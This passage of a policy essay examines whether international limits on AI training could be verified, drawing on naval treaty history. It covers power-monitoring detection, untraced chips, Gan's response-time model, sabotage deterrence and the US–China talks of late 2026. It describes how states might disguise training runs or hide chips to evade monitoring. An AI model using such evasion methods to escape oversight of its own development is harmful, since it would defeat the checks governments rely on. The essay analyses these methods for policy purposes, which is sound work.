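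The first three methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade them until engineers solve many problems. Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff for a secret project. Scher and Thiergart find that most of the mechanisms they studied need years of development. A small secure processor attached to each chip might take less than two years to design and test.

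Detection could be fast in a building where inspectors already have sensors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that monitoring electricity use over a long training run catches most disguised runs within a day. The most effective disguise nearly doubles the compute needed for the same result, so a cheater using it to make up seven months would need almost four times the permitted compute instead of about twice. Naval attachés could not impose a similar burden on Japan, because lying about a ship's draught required no extra resources.

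The parties would also have to find hidden buildings. That becomes intractable as the cap falls, and efficiency gains would force them to lower it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that researchers using public sources have located the facilities that house only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They have traced 15.7 million to an owner, leaving 4.5 million untraced. Those chips are not necessarily hidden, and intelligence agencies surely know more than the public, but 4.5 million would be enough for about 140 runs at 100 times the cap.

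Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the few factories that make them, instead of searching for secret data centres. The naval equivalent would be counting armour plates at the steelworks. That might have exposed the *Littorio*, because her extra weight was in the steel orders long before she floated. Tracking chips from the factory does not help with those that left before tracking began. Scher and colleagues would have police and intelligence agencies look for these.

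Monitoring can also reveal more than the parties want to share. An inspector could have worked out a ship's weight from its draught marks and fuel gauges without learning anything about its torpedoes. Daley expects that records of chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, where its bottlenecks are and how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. A government that fears this releases less data, which makes its rival less certain and leads it to ask for more. Better analysis could make the problem worse, because software that finds a forbidden run can also find other secrets.

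Daley adds that technical measurements cannot determine how much uncertainty is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Neither side derived its number from seismology, and the treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

### How long a state would have to respond

Early detection helps only if there is still time to act. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time two rivals would have during an agreed pause in AI development. In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader and gets most of its progress by copying. If it secretly resumed work while the leader remained paused, it would need twelve months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap closes.

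The time a follower would need to catch up in secret shrinks even if both countries obey the pause. Both go on acquiring chips, doubling their compute every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. If it started after one year, the follower would need 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years 5.7 months, even though the visible lead would not have changed. The naval building holiday had no such effect, because a shipyard without orders tends to lose workers rather than grow.

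Gan treats detection as a chance event that is equally likely in every month:

chance of detection in time = 1 − e^(−m × w)

Here *m* is the average number of detections a month and *w* the number of months available to respond. In the example, cheating is worth 0.7 more than keeping the agreement if it goes undetected and 1.5 less if it is caught in time. By the same rule as in the naval cases, cheating is worse on average than complying once the chance of timely detection exceeds 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32 per cent.

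| Month of the pause | Months available to respond | Average months to detection that would deter cheating | Average months to detection that would catch nine in ten cheaters in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 3.7 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 2.5 |

The last column applies Gan's formula to a stricter standard. The difference matters because the weaker standard assumes that a rival calculates correctly and cares about the penalty. Under that standard, a rival that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. A government that wanted to catch nine cheaters in ten would need six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country in the example would agree to pay for.

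Even the weaker standard becomes too expensive as the time to respond shrinks. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, the agreement is worthwhile only until month 18.9. Halving that cost extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries also verifiably do the same safety research, the agreement is worth more to them and lasts until month 25.5. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts. The shrinking response time depends less on those choices because it results from growing compute.

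The threat to resume development must also be believable. When Gan uses the pessimistic risk estimates from the scenario behind the model, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a leader who discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than start racing. Its rival could then cheat without fear of retaliation until safety research made a race less dangerous. The Washington treaty had a milder form of this defect, since the customary remedy for a violation involving one heavy cruiser was to release every fleet from its limits.

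### Whether a small lead could be decisive

How much cheating a state can tolerate depends on how much advantage a lead of a few months gives. The argument that such a lead could be decisive relies on AI systems speeding up AI research. In Gan's scenario, it takes 18 months to progress from systems that automate programming to systems that surpass human scientists in every field, with the first half of that progress taking 15 months and the second half three. A rival six months behind would be less than halfway there when the leader finished. Scher and colleagues also think this feedback could produce greatly superhuman AI within months or a few years.

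However, leads in AI have so far been hard to keep. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. Chinese laboratories learn from the outputs of American models, published research and methods that others have already shown to work. But a model trained in secret and kept from customers would give rivals much less to copy, so a lead gained by cheating might last longer than one gained openly.

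A temporary lead also doesn't guarantee victory. In Gan's main example, a follower that secretly overtakes a paused leader has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at about an eighth of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons, so a lead in AI would settle their rivalry only if the leading country could disable the other's weapons or make them irrelevant before the other caught up.

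Neither view has been put to a real test, and whether an agreement is possible depends on which is right. Gan finds that two equally capable countries cannot begin an agreement at the baseline cost if a six-month lead is enough to win. If winning takes a twelve-month lead, an agreement between them can last about a year.

Politicians may act before anyone has calculated what margin is safe. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States must be to slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer. Japan's admirals had a figure for the fleet ratio they thought they needed, though it rested on a rule of thumb. A government without such a figure may treat any violation as intolerable and any lead as too small.

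### Sabotage in place of retaliation

A state that could not retaliate after losing an AI race might threaten to stop its rival from finishing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state bidding for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

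The idea has some merit because large data centres are fixed, conspicuous and dependent on outside electricity, and a potential attacker can watch them without permission. The threat of attack also adds a penalty for cheating that was missing in the 1930s, when a navy caught cheating had little to fear except that others would catch up.

But missile submarines deter because an attacker cannot reach them, whereas the threat of sabotage works only while both sides' data centres remain exposed. Each side has good reason to bury, guard or disperse its own, and once one side succeeds, the threat of sabotage deters only the other.

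Sabotage must also come before the rival finishes training the model and copies it to other machines. That requires early detection, which current methods cannot guarantee, and 320 chips in an ordinary building would not be an obvious target. A successful strike on a known site might delay the rival by only the four to twelve months needed to build another.

The trigger for an attack is also unclear. AI capability rises gradually through lawful improvements in efficiency, and no single event corresponds to laying a keel. A vague trigger may lead a government to attack a harmless project, as the Americans might have attacked Pacific islands that had no guns on them in 1935, but a rival can stop just short of a precise one. Bombing a nuclear power's data centre also risks a war far worse than most violations, so the rival may not believe the threat. A state that expects an attack could hurry,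 as the American building programme helped persuade Japan's leaders to fight in 1941.

Sabotage is therefore a poor substitute for assured retaliation, though it might discourage large and visible projects. Scher and colleagues reserve it for cases where diplomacy and sanctions have failed, within a treaty that also provides inspectors. Finke mentions a less violent alternative, in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI hardware and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This would work faster than sanctions and destroy nothing, but it requires trustworthy locks on the chips, which Finke assumes governments will not have.

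### Talks and proposals in late 2026

Governments have started to talk about AI risks but have not agreed on any limit to verify. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would hold the first meeting of this dialogue by November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent said before the trip that the aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and open a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

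Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be harder to check than a ship's weight, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved it. The incident channel is closer to Daley's modest bargain because it offers warning without a cap, but it covers accidents, not planned training runs.

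AI companies have proposed going further. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the main training of the company's next leading model by at least six weeks, until January. He also proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments before training, tests by public bodies or licensed auditors, and independent experts working inside each company. Those experts would have continuous access, which naval attachés never had, but they would work under American law and could reassure China only if it trusted them.

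OpenAI's leaders answered the same day with a proposal for flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. Limiting capability directly would avoid the problem of efficiency gains. But the naval powers limited tonnage because nobody could measure fighting power. Finke notes that researchers still have no definition of AI capability levels that would withstand deliberate evasion.

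The American government has so far relied on a voluntary accord with AI companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of models, and to aim for a review by a committee of each company's board by 31 January 2027.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Qian quotes, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. ChinaTalk is more optimistic, arguing that the United States could restrict its companies without an agreement and probably stay ahead, since Chinese laboratories would then have less new work to follow. If efficiency triples every year, Anthropic's six-week delay is equivalent to about a 14 per cent overrun in compute. The company gave up that much voluntarily, although it continued smaller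 experiments during the delay.
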